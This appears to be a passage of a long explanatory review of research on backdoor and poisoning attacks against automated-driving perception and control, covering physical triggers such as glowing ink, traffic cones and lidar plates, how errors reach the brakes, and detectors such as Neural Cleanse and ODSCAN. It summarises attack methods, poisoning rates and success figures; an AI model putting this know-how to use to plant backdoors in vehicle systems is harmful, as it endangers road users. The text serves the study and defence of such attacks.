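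| Fake beard | Faces | 100 | 100 |
| Tennis ball | Animals | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Phone | Animals | 56.4 | 61.5 |

Dao and colleagues conclude that the hidden attack can outperform the open one. But each result comes from only three runs, which differ by several points, so it would be safer to read the last two rows as about equal. The test was also somewhat lenient, because half of the trigger photographs used for scoring had already been used to make the poison.

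To conceal the poison, the attacker also needs photographs of the source class with the trigger, permission or opportunity to alter pictures of the target class, and knowledge of the victim's network design. When Dao and colleagues prepared the poison for one of four network designs and trained a different one, the success rate was between 0% and 2.4%. Preparing it on all four raised the rate to 87% or more for three of them and 37% for the fourth. However, the victim's design was always among the four, so this doesn't show that the attack works against an unknown network.

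Success also varies with the target. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* by Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), the tennis ball made the classifier mistake cats for the target animal only 10% to 36% of the time across five targets, with the same share of poison and limit on changes. The 2026 version improved the method but also changed the target to a koala, and it reports results for one randomly chosen pair of classes per trigger.

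The 2024 version describes accidental activation as a key limitation, since other objects, or people other than the intended one, can also produce the target label. For one pair of volunteers, sunglasses caused the target error 26% of the time with no trigger images added to the training set. The researchers suspected that the target person's eyeglasses resembled the sunglasses, and removing the pictures with strong trigger-like features sharply reduced the attack's success. An attacker could look for such a resemblance in a public dataset and choose a trigger to match it, so that part of the backdoor would come from photographs the attacker had not poisoned.

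An investigator who searches the training pictures will find no wrong labels and no tennis ball near a koala, even if the altered pictures are still in the dataset.

### Triggers that someone can switch on

Until someone removes it, a sticker affects every passing car that runs the backdoored model. It is also visible as soon as the attacker puts it up, which may be long before the intended car arrives. Later work tries to remove the delay between placing a trigger and activating it by making the trigger depend on light.

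Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, describe an earlier attack, LaserGuider (2024), that used a spot of laser light on a traffic sign as its trigger. An attacker can switch the laser on and off from a distance, but the light is visible, so a witness could trace it to its source.

Yuan and colleagues instead mark the sign with fluorescent ink, which is transparent in ordinary light and glows under ultraviolet light. Wu, Liu and colleagues use the same idea in *FRBAT*, another paper from the 2026 AAAI conference. In FIGhost, the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download, whereas in FRBAT the attacker can only add poisoned images to a dataset and doesn't know the victim's network or training method.

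Wu and colleagues trained four network designs on German, Belgian and Chinese traffic signs with 5% of the images poisoned. On edited pictures, the attack's average success rate was about 97% for each country. When only 1% of the images were poisoned, the attack on one of the designs succeeded 91% of the time on German signs but only 9% on Belgian ones. They attribute the gap to the much larger German dataset, where 1% amounts to many more pictures. This fits the suspicion that the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

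For the physical test, Wu and colleagues put one sign on a closed test road and photographed it from up to four metres away and 25 degrees to either side. By day, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time at one and two metres. They give no daytime rate for three and four metres because the glowing pattern was no longer clearly visible. At night, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time up to three metres, but at four metres the rate ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the angle.

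Yuan and colleagues tested attacks at longer distances on two object detectors and two models that answer questions about pictures. The attacks aimed to hide a sign, make a blank sign look like a real one, or change one sign into another. At five metres, they succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time for every combination of model and aim. The success rate stayed fairly high up to about 20 metres, then dropped significantly because the sign was too small in the picture.

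Brighter surroundings weakened the attack here as well. For one detector, the rate fell from 100% to 88% as illumination rose from 1,000 to 3,000 lux. The paper also reports a rate of 95% for the same detector in sunny weather. Full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux, so this result is hard to reconcile with the fall at 3,000 lux unless the sign stood in shade or the sun was low.

### Inspecting the sign afterwards

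In FRBAT, the researchers filmed the sign for a minute while they switched the ultraviolet light on and off. In the frames they show, the model gave the wrong label with 99% and 79% confidence while the ink glowed, and the correct label with at least 98% confidence each time the light was off. If the engineers from the opening example drove past again with the light off, they would also see the model read the sign correctly, without anyone having removed a sticker.

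The ink on Wu and colleagues' sign was still there when the light was off, so their claim that the attack leaves no lasting trace is true only for the naked eye. An inspector with an ultraviolet light should be able to find the mark unless someone has cleaned or replaced the sign. A laser spot leaves nothing on the sign, so evidence of it would have to come from witnesses or from pictures taken while it was there.

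A switchable trigger also changes the pattern of errors. With an ordinary sticker, an investigator can check whether other cars running the same classifier misread the same sign that week, and repeated identical errors would point to something on the sign. A switchable trigger may affect one car but not the next, and a single error among hundreds of correct readings looks like an ordinary mistake. The other cars' correct readings are therefore weak evidence that nobody interfered.

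However, the attacker has to come close to the sign to mark it, and a lamp has to be nearby when the error occurs. Yuan and colleagues say their attack may fail when the lamp is more than 20 metres from the sign. Investigators can look for both the marking and the lamp in footage from any nearby security camera.

Evidence that someone shone a light at a sign would not show that the car's model had a backdoor, because evasion attacks can also use light. Wu and colleagues compare their method with two such attacks, one using a laser beam and the other infrared light.

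### The places and cameras behind the results

A dash in the table marks a cell without a single comparable figure.

| Study | Task and trigger | Poisoning rate | Success on edited images | Success on real photographs | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhai and colleagues | Small photographs; grey square | Varies by attack | 100% | All of an unstated number of prints | Prints, near and far |
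| Qian and colleagues | Detecting people; printed face | 10% of labelled objects | 86% | – | One corridor, one rooftop |
| Wang and colleagues | Dogs and food; everyday objects | 5% | 90–97% | 59–68% | 100 photographs per trigger |
| Dao and colleagues | Faces and animals; worn or nearby objects | 0.23–0.29% | – | 62–100% with whole network retrained | Ten volunteers; cats in varied settings |
| Yuan and colleagues | Traffic signs; glowing ink | – | – | 94–100% at 5 m | One closed road |
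| Wu and colleagues | Traffic signs; glowing ink | 5% | About 97% | 90–100% at 1–2 m by day; 50–100% at 1–4 m by night | One closed road |

The face results have the broadest support, with 9,790 photographs of people wearing trigger objects, though all of them show the same ten volunteers. The evidence for road signs is much thinner. FIGhost reports 24 main success rates for different models, datasets and aims, all based on the same 104 photographs taken with one model of phone. If the photographs were independent trials, a score of 98 out of 104 would be compatible with a true rate between about 88% and 97%. But they share a road, a camera and a trigger, so they are not independent, and even that range is a poor guide to the success rate in another place.

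The physical tests of the size-adaptive trigger were similarly small. Qian and colleagues recorded three videos in the corridor and six on the rooftop, all with one phone and one printed T-shirt. They tested rain and blur on edited pictures, and built computer-generated scenes to control distance and light more exactly than they could outdoors.

A car's camera differs from a phone in its lens, sensor and exposure, and any of these could change how a faint glow or a small sticker appears. The longest distance in the FRBAT test was four metres, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in about 0.3 seconds. Before getting that close, the car's camera would already have photographed the sign many times. At the same speed, the car would cover the 20 metres in FIGhost in about 1.4 seconds. Yuan and colleagues argue that a vehicle makes its decision only once it is close enough to recognise the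 sign, but they tested recognition models on photographs and did not test how a vehicle responds to a series of conflicting readings.

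## Tests on driving perception and whole vehicles

After a car's classifier labels a stop sign, several other pieces of software process the label before it can affect the brakes. Most experiments test only the label, but a backdoor is dangerous on the road only if the error persists through these later steps.

### From the camera to the brakes

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) review 48 studies of attacks on the sensing systems of automated cars. *SoK*, their review, divides driving software into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. Planning works out where the car is, predicts what other road users will do, and chooses a path and a speed. Control turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking commands. Each stage relies on the output of the one before, so a mistake in perception can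 affect braking unless something catches it first.

A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame, so it can discard a label that appears in only one frame. But if a wrong label persists, agreement between frames makes it look more reliable.

Many cars also have lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves and also measures speed. Software can combine these sensors with the camera in two ways. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their results. It projects the lidar's box *b*_L into the camera picture and treats it as the same object as the camera's box *b*_C if the two overlap enough:

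$$\frac{\text{area}\,(\text{Proj}(b_L)\cap b_C)}{\text{area}\,(\text{Proj}(b_L)\cup b_C)}>\tau$$

The designer sets the threshold τ. In early fusion, a single network receives data from both sensors before it detects anything, and training determines how much each sensor influences the output.

Neither method helps much when the camera misreads a stop sign. Lidar can confirm a flat plate on a pole, and at close range perhaps that it has eight sides, but it can't read the word. Fusion is more useful when the camera misses an obstacle or detects one that isn't there, because several sensors can check whether an object is there.

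For signs, a map is probably the better check. If it shows a stop line at the junction, the planner can stop the car whatever the camera detects. But a map won't include a sign that a road crew put up that morning, and maps go out of date, so the designer has to decide whether the car follows the map or the camera when they disagree. Khan and colleagues note that academic researchers have little access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles, so outsiders often can't tell how a particular car resolves these conflicts.

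### Twenty-nine readings of one sign

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can first read a sign from 40 metres away. It covers that distance in 2.9 seconds, and a classifier that runs ten times a second produces 29 readings. Suppose also that the car stops only after three correct readings in a row. Let *c* be the chance that any one reading is correct, and *q*ₙ the chance that no such run has occurred after *n* readings. If the readings are independent, then for *n* of 4 or more

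$$q_n=q_{n-1}-(1-c)\,c^3\,q_{n-4}$$

with *q*₀ = *q*₁ = *q*₂ = 1 and *q*₃ = 1 − *c*³. The term after the minus sign is the chance that the first run ends exactly at reading *n*, which requires a wrong reading followed by three correct ones, and no earlier run.

With a 90% error rate, *c* is 0.1 and the car has about a 2% chance of stopping. With a 50% error rate, it has about a 90% chance of stopping, so an attack that works on half of all photographs would fail on about nine approaches out of ten.

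The car also has to stop before the junction. Braking fairly firmly, at 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop, so it must decide within the first 16 metres, or about 11 readings. Its chance of stopping in time is about 55% at the 50% error rate and less than 1% at the 90% rate.

These figures are still misleading, because the readings are not independent. The car moves only 1.4 metres between readings, and the sticker, light and camera stay the same, so whatever caused one error will probably cause another. In the extreme case, all 29 readings are right or all 29 are wrong, and the car has a 10% chance of stopping at the 90% error rate and a 50% chance at the 50% rate. Correlated errors make a strong trigger less reliable, and a weak one much more dangerous, than independent errors would.

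The order of the errors also affects whether a car stops, and a success rate averaged over a set of photographs doesn't show that order. In the FIGhost tests, the glowing ink lost much of its effect beyond about 20 metres. If a car read the sign correctly from 40 metres to 20 and wrongly after that, its average error rate would be about 50%, but it would begin braking after the first three readings. Whether it kept braking would depend on how much weight the software gave to the newest reading. If the errors came first, the correct readings might come too late for the car to stop.

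### Recorded scenes

In the studies least like a test on a moving vehicle, researchers record real objects with real sensors and run the detector on the recordings. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in three detectors that find cars in lidar data and one that combines lidar with camera images. The trigger was a metal plate, about 20 by 30 centimetres, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. Its paint scattered laser light in many directions, so the lidar received a strong reflection from most angles.

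For training, the team added simulated plates to 15% of the scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and changed the annotations so that the box around the car shrank or disappeared. They then recorded about 500 outdoor scenes with real plates. The success rate averaged 93.50% across the four detectors.

That number is ambiguous because Chaturvedi and colleagues describe success in two ways. In the main test, where the backdoor shrank the detected car, they define it as the proportion by which the bounding box shrinks. Elsewhere they describe it as the share of samples in which the backdoor activates. A car that detects an undersized obstacle in the right place might still brake for it. Making the obstacle disappear would be worse, and they report a 95% success rate for that on one of the lidar detectors.

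Lookalike signs printed on paper still scored between 46% and 51% on the fused detector. Either paper reflects enough laser light to act as a trigger some of the time, or the measure includes shrinkage unrelated to the trigger.

The fused detector was no safer than the others, with an attack success rate of 95.91%. Chaturvedi and colleagues had not altered the camera images in its poisoned training scenes, so the images showed an ordinary car while the annotations gave it the wrong size or left it out. To fit those annotations, the network had to rely on the lidar data and ignore accurate camera images. Early fusion has this weakness because the same poisoned labels train the response to both sensors. In late fusion, a separately trained camera detector would presumably still have detected the car, and the software would have had to resolve the disagreement between the two detectors.

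Lane detectors output the positions of lane lines instead of a label, and a car may steer directly by those positions. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called DBALD in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. They assume the attacker has the training data and knows which detector the victim will use. They used an image-generating model to add a patch of mud or a traffic cone to 10% of the training images, and altered the annotations to remove, rotate or shift the lane lines sideways.

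On edited test pictures with mud, the average success rate for each of the four detectors was between 67% and 76% in city scenes and between 81% and 95% on highways. Liao and colleagues then took 100 photographs with real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night. They tested one detector with the attack that moves the lines sideways, which had a success rate of 57%. They attribute the drop to the detector not having been retrained on pictures from such places. When they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%.

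They define this rate as a share of the points along the lane lines, so it doesn't mean that 57 of the 100 photographs would have misled a car. A few badly placed points might not affect the steering, or might be enough to pull the car out of its lane. Nobody drove a vehicle with the backdoored detector, so the experiment doesn't show which would happen.

### Simulated cars and small robots

In a simulator, the car's steering changes what its camera records next, so an error can grow or correct itself. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used this feedback to study an evasion attack in *Beyond Crash*. Their results show what it takes to influence a car for more than a moment, but because the attack was not a backdoor, they are not evidence about backdoors.

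Sun and colleagues tested an attack in which a car with a screen on its rear drives ahead of the victim. The screen displays patterns that pull the victim's steering to one side, to lead it to a destination the attacker has chosen. They tested the attack on two driving models in the CARLA driving simulator. Both models turn camera pictures and navigation data into a path without a separate sign classifier. Each model followed the attacker to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes.

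The attack worked less often on longer routes, succeeding across both models on 25 of 26 routes with one junction but only 20 of 26 with three. The victim replans its path from each new image and keeps steering back toward its own route, so the attacker's software monitors it through a rear camera and changes the pattern whenever the victim turns too little. After these changes, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction only 73% of the time for one model and 79% for the other.

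A sticker or a traffic cone can't adjust like this. A fixed trigger would have to work at every junction to divert a car over a long route, but it can make the car miss a stop sign by working only for the second or so in which the car determines whether to brake.

Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, put the backdoor at the other end of the chain, in the controllers for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Their attack needs no fault in the vision model. One of the two controllers they studied, known as PID, computes its command *u* at each time step *k* from the error *e*, such as the difference between the measured and the desired gap to the car ahead:

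$$u_k=K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i\,T_s+K_d\,\frac{e_k-e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and its rate of change, and *T*ₛ is the time between steps. Engineers can choose the constants *K* from recorded drives. Burbano and colleagues altered part of such a recording so that the resulting controller behaved normally in ordinary traffic but overreacted to disturbances with a particular rhythm, much as a child's swing goes higher when the pushes match its own rhythm. They chose the alterations to maximise

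$$\lVert G\rVert_\infty=\sup_{\omega}\;\sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big)$$

where *G* describes how the controlled car responds to a disturbance of frequency ω, and σ_max is the greatest amplification at that frequency. The whole expression is the amplification at the worst frequency.

For cruise control, the trigger is a car ahead that speeds up and slows down in a particular rhythm. For lane keeping, it is a series of patches on the road that make the measured lane centre swing from side to side. LQR, the second controller in the table, minimises a weighted combination of errors and control effort.

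| Simulated test | No backdoor | Backdoored PID | Backdoored LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, lead car accelerating at up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 33% | 78% |
| Crashes, lead car accelerating at 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the car's width that crossed the lane line | 0% | 62% | 43% |

In one simulated crash, the victim's car hit the car in front at a relative speed of about 19 km/h. The attacker's car, one further ahead, drove on undamaged.

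The zero in the last row is only partly reassuring, because Burbano and colleagues chose the weakest disturbance that made a car with no backdoor touch the line. The patches therefore also pushed a normal car to the edge of its lane. The backdoored PID controller took the car about 1.3 metres further.

The researchers repeated the cruise-control attack in a laboratory with two small robots travelling at 1 m/s. The backdoored robot collided in half of the runs when the lead robot changed speed slightly, and in every run when the changes were larger. A robot without the backdoor never collided. There were few runs, and the robots had far more time to react, relative to their size, than cars on a motorway.

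An automated testing tool that searches for dangerous manoeuvres found only one crash in 60 runs, 30 for each controller. It always chose the action that brought a collision closer, whereas the trigger first lets the gap grow. An investigator who examined only the camera software after a crash caused by the trigger would also find nothing wrong. But a controller has only a handful of constants, so engineers can calculate its response at every frequency, while they have no comparable way to check a vision model against every possible picture. Burbano and colleagues describe a tuning method for LQR that guarantees a limit on the amplification, as long as tampering with the data stays below a set size.

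### A backdoored lane detector on real vehicles

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) is the oldest of these studies and the only one in which a backdoored vision model steered a vehicle outside a laboratory. Han and colleagues attacked four lane detectors, each based on a different method. The trigger was two traffic cones in the next lane, one upright and one lying on its side. Single cones are common on roads, but Han and colleagues did not find this arrangement in the traffic datasets they inspected.

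They pasted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training pictures and redrew the lane lines in the wrong direction. They consider an ordinary success rate a poor measure here, since two attacks with the same rate can send a car in very different directions. Instead, they measured the angle between the direction to the true end of the lane and the direction to the end the model predicted. The table gives the average angle in degrees over 50 test pictures.

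| Poisoned training pictures | Cones in test picture | SCNN | LaneATT | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | Yes | 22.3 | 24.6 | 15.8 | 23.4 |
| 100 | Yes | 24.6 | 25.4 | 20.8 | 24.6 |
| 100 | No | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Twenty poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set, were enough for nearly the full effect on three of the four detectors. The cones hardly affected a clean model, so the large angles come from the backdoor.

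A second version of the attack passes a check of the annotations. Developers usually shrink pictures before training, and Han and colleagues altered some pictures so that shrinking changed what they showed. At full size, an altered picture showed a right-hand bend with no cones, and its lane lines were annotated correctly. After shrinking, it showed a left-hand bend with the cones but kept the annotation for the right-hand bend. The resulting angles averaged between 21 and 35 degrees. Inspecting the shrunken pictures could have revealed the mismatch, but shrinking and training usually run as one automatic process.

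The physical tests used an Apollo development vehicle from the Chinese company Baidu and an unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. With the second version of the backdoor, the ground vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, turned left and hit roadside trees.

The crash shows that a lane detector's error can pass through planning and control and affect how a vehicle moves. The main account of the tests gives examples but not the number of runs, so it is unknown how often this would happen. The account also does not describe a map or second sensor that could have overridden the camera, which a more elaborate car might have.

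### How serious is the risk on the road?

These attacks could pose a serious risk. Han and colleagues point out that developers of automated vehicles commonly send their pictures to outside firms for annotation, where someone could alter both the pictures and the lane labels. Their results suggest that a few dozen poisoned pictures may be enough to plant a backdoor, at least in a small dataset. The maker could then install the same model in every car of a fleet, and the trigger, a pair of cones beside the road, would give nobody a reason to intervene.

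One argument that the risk is remote is that a carmaker can close the easiest route for an attack by collecting its own pictures and checking its annotators. An attacker who still got in would need the trigger to work through the car's own camera, for long enough to register in the tracker, and at a place where the false detection doesn't conflict with the map or another sensor. Attack success fell from over 90% on some datasets to 57% on photographs of real cones, which suggests that the camera alone is a substantial obstacle.

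Multiplying the chances of getting past each obstacle would understate the overall chance, because the obstacles, like the 29 readings, are not independent. A wrong label gets past the tracker if it persists, and in the MOBA experiment one poisoned dataset compromised the whole fused detector. The map is a more independent check, unless the maker builds it with cars that run the same backdoored classifier.

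The review by Khan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that adding sensors is a general defence. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose sensor fusion as a defence, but Khan and colleagues find that such proposals often lack evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question. In their own simulation, they inserted the same false pedestrian into camera images and lidar data, and they report that this can defeat early fusion. They edited the data directly and do not claim that an attacker could produce the same signals on a real road.

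The review covers backdoors much less, classing only three of its 48 studies as data poisoning. One of the three is the traffic cone experiment. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests. Most of the others used recorded data or simulation, so they can't show how a complete vehicle would have responded.

On this evidence, the risk probably varies widely between cars and situations. A sticker on a permanent stop sign seems unlikely to endanger a car whose map includes the sign and whose maker controls its training data. A car is more exposed if it steers by camera alone, meets a temporary sign, or depends on purchased data or a downloaded model. To measure the difference, researchers would have to install a backdoored model in a car's complete driving system and drive the car repeatedly past the trigger at road speeds on a closed track, switching the map and the other sensors on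 and off in turn.

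## Detection experiments on data, models and live inputs

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training images, the finished model, or the images the model receives in use, depending on which of these the developer has access to. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) point out in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* that people who use a classifier in a phone app never see its training data, and that the owners of an older system may have lost theirs. A carmaker that buys its sign-reading software from a supplier is in a similar position.

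Four of the best-known detectors appeared in 2018 and 2019. Wenger and colleagues report that researchers had tested them only on digital triggers before the group's own experiments in 2020.

### Two clusters under one label

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, search the training data. Their method relies on the fact that a backdoored model can reach one answer for two different reasons. It labels an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the features of that sign, and a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because of the sticker. The difference should appear in the activations, or neuron outputs, of the last hidden layer, just before the network computes its score for each label. The method has five steps:

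1. Train the network on the suspect dataset, including any poison.
2. Run every training image through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take the images under one label and compress each one's activations to a few numbers, because distances between points become uninformative when each point has very many coordinates.
4. Divide these images into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing.
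5. Decide whether either cluster is poison, then repeat for the next label.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even when all the images are clean. One test is to compare their sizes. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, k-means almost always separated poisoned images from legitimate ones, while the images under a clean label split into roughly equal halves. A small cluster is therefore suspicious. Another test is the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are. If *a* is an image's average distance to the others in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the other cluster, the image's score is

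$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average over all images is close to 1 for two well-separated clusters and close to 0 for an arbitrary division. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

The slowest test is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the images left out. If the images are legitimate, the new model gives most of them the same label they had in the training data. If they are stop signs with a sticker, the new model has not learned to link the sticker to the attacker's label, so it classifies most of them as "stop". The investigator then also knows which kind of sign the attacker altered.

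Chen and colleagues tested the method on pictures of American road signs, adding a digital image of a Post-it note to the poisoned stop signs. A mosaic of the pictures in the suspicious "speed limit" cluster showed stop signs with notes on them. This gives an investigator very direct evidence, since it includes both the trigger and the poisoned images.

Spectral Signatures also examines activations one label at a time, but it looks for outliers. It subtracts the average activation, uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the activations vary most, and removes the images whose activations lie furthest along it. If poisoned images activate different neurons from clean ones, the poisoned images should account for much of that variation.

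Both methods work only when clean and poisoned images differ visibly inside the network. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* gives the example of a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10, which leaves clean and poisoned images too similar to separate. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that Activation Clustering also failed to distinguish images with accidental triggers from clean ones.

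### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A developer without the training data can search the model itself. In trigger reconstruction, a program looks for the smallest change to a picture that forces the model to give one particular answer. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of this kind, does this for every label in turn. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN*, write the search in a form that, with the symbols used earlier for the training objective, becomes

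$$x\oplus t=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot p$$

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\ell\big(\theta,\,x\oplus t,\,y_t\big)+\sum m$$

Here *p* is a pattern of colours and *m* is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A 0 leaves that pixel of the clean picture *x* unchanged, and a 1 replaces it with the pattern. The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the altered picture the label *y*ₜ, and the last term is the total size of the mask. Unlike training, the search keeps the weights θ fixed and adjusts the picture.

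Almost any label is reachable if the mask is large enough to cover the sign. The clue to a backdoor is a label that needs a much smaller mask than the rest. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly score. If *s*ₖ is the size of the mask for label *k*, and "med" stands for the median, the score is

$$A_k=\frac{|\,s_k-\text{med}(s)\,|}{1.4826\times\text{med}\,|\,s-\text{med}(s)\,|}$$

Suppose a classifier has five labels, four of which need masks of size 95, 100, 104 and 110, while "speed limit" needs only 30. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 5, so "speed limit" scores 9.4. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when an unusually small mask scores more than 2. If the trigger were a larger object and the "speed limit" mask had size 90, the score would be 1.3.

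Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on pictures of every class, but an attacker may want a sticker to affect only stop signs. Xiang and colleagues therefore search each pair of classes for the smallest change that moves most pictures from one class to the other. With 40 labels, this means 1,560 searches instead of 40. They also allow for classes that the model tends to confuse, since a small change can move pictures between them even without a backdoor. They designed the method for changes too faint to see and leave visible objects to other work.

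### Mixing live pictures with others

STRIP checks each picture as it arrives by blending it with random clean pictures and running every mixture through the model. When an ordinary stop sign is blended with another picture, the model usually gives no label high confidence. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the model should still give the target label with high confidence, whatever the other picture shows.

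Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, turns this into a test. If *p*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives label *k* for mixture *n*, the average entropy over *N* mixtures is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k}p_{nk}\log_2 p_{nk}$$

With five labels, *H* is about 2.3 when the model gives them all the same probability, and about 0.1 when it gives one of them a probability of 0.99 every time. STRIP raises an alarm if *H* falls below a threshold, which the user sets by choosing what share of clean pictures may cause false alarms.

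### The tests with stickers, sunglasses and bandanas

Wenger and colleagues ran the published code for all four detectors on their face-recognition models, leaving out the earrings because they had failed as a trigger. They had poisoned a quarter of the training images. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected, of poisoned training images that the two data scans found, and of pictures with a trigger that STRIP caught.

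| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |
| Clean items wrongly flagged | – | – | 58–74 | 5 |

Neural Cleanse works best when a small, fixed pattern activates the backdoor. A bandana covers much of the face, so the mask for the target label may be no smaller than the masks for other labels. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Neural Cleanse missed every model with a tattoo trigger, and the tattoos were small. The search may also work less well when the trigger shifts and tilts as the head turns. Wenger and colleagues do not report how often Neural Cleanse flagged clean models, so the 60% detection rate for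 the dots is hard to judge.

They blame the failure of the two data scans on the assumption that triggered and clean pictures activate different neurons. In a VGG16 model, the correlation between the two sets of activations ranged from 0.33 to 0.86, depending on the object and the layer. They suggest that the network already represents real objects such as sunglasses, so it doesn't need separate neurons for them. But they don't report the correlation between two sets of clean pictures, which would show whether these values are unusually high. The sunglasses had the lowest correlation, yet neither scan did markedly better on them.

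Another reason may be the amount of poison. With 428 clean photographs of ten people and about 143 poisoned ones, the target label would have had about 43 clean photographs and more than three times as many poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues treat the smaller cluster as poison because they assume that the attacker has poisoned no more than half the images. If the test followed that rule, it would often have flagged the clean photographs, which would explain why Activation Clustering flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones. Its result, and probably that of Spectral Signatures, is therefore weak evidence of how these methods would perform on a large dataset in which poison makes up a small part of each label.

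STRIP failed because a real object used as a trigger, unlike a bright digital square, fades when STRIP blends the photograph with other images. The model then gives the blends various labels, as it does for a clean picture.

### Scanning object detectors

The software that finds signs in a street scene is usually an object detector, and reconstructing a trigger from a detector is much harder than from a classifier. SSD, one common design, generates 8,732 candidate boxes for each picture. It then discards boxes with low confidence and boxes that overlap a better one, leaving about eight on everyday photographs. A trigger might change a label, hide an object, create one that isn't there or move a box. A defender searching for the trigger doesn't know which of these effects to look for, where to put the trigger or which box it should affect.

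ODSCAN, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, starts by narrowing the search to five pairs of true and wrong labels. The user needs the model's weights and a few clean pictures, usually about 20 per class. ODSCAN pastes random patches on and near the objects in these pictures, records which wrong labels gain the most, and keeps the five most promising pairs. Poisoned training tends to bring the two classes involved in an attack closer together, so even an arbitrary patch can hint at which pair was attacked.

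For each pair, ODSCAN then reconstructs a patch using the candidate boxes before the detector discards any. It first pushes all the relevant boxes towards the wrong label, then after a few rounds gives more weight to those that respond more than others. It also restricts the patch to simple shapes such as triangles and rectangles, because an attacker can train a backdoor to respond only to a precise shape.

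Cheng and colleagues note that a well-chosen patch can mislead even a detector without a backdoor more than half the time. ODSCAN therefore reports a backdoor only if the patch succeeds on at least 60% of the pictures and the model's confidence in the wrong label is at least 0.8. The confidence test improved accuracy by more than eight percentage points in a trial on 24 models.

Cheng and colleagues compared ODSCAN with four scanners that they adapted from image classification. The models covered three datasets and three detector designs, but ABS could not run on one design.

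| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged (%) | Clean models flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 35 | 20 |
| Tabor | 32 | 10 |
| Pixel | 18 | 7 |
| ABS | 34 | 14 |
| ODSCAN | 95 | 6 |

Individual results vary around the averages. On SSD models trained on a synthetic dataset, ODSCAN found 88% of the backdoors and flagged 19% of the clean models. These percentages are consistent with 14 out of 16 and 3 out of 16, so one model changes them by about six points.

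The models came from TrojAI, a competition run over several years by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams received example models, some with backdoors, and built scanners that the organisers tested on other models. The main score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a scanner ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Two rounds involved object detectors:

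| Round | ODSCAN | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10: one dataset, two detector designs, two kinds of attack | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| 13: four datasets, three detector designs, four kinds of attack | 0.926 | 0.763 |

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the winner of round 10 combined trigger reconstruction with a meta-classifier, a program trained on the weights of many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. That approach works well when the suspect model resembles the training examples. In the more varied round 13, the best score from weight analysis alone was 0.694. An investigator with one supplier's model and no similar examples is in a position closer to that of round 13, or worse.

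All of these TrojAI results concern triggers stamped into image files. ODSCAN usually limits its patch to a square 5% to 10% as wide as the picture, which might suit a Post-it note on a nearby sign but not a bandana or a pair of traffic cones. Cheng and colleagues got good results with more complicated triggers, including a hollow circle and a picture of a traffic sign, but they had specified which target label the scanner should examine.

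ODSCAN's closest test to a physical trigger used a backdoor activated by two ordinary objects appearing together. For example, a person near a traffic light might be detected as a car. The attacker changes only the annotations, not the pictures. ODSCAN detected 39 of 40 models with this backdoor and raised no false alarms on the clean models in the test. It can reconstruct a patch that resembles one of the objects, which is encouraging for real triggers. But the training pictures came from the competition's synthetic dataset, so the test doesn't show whether ODSCAN would do as well with objects photographed on a road.

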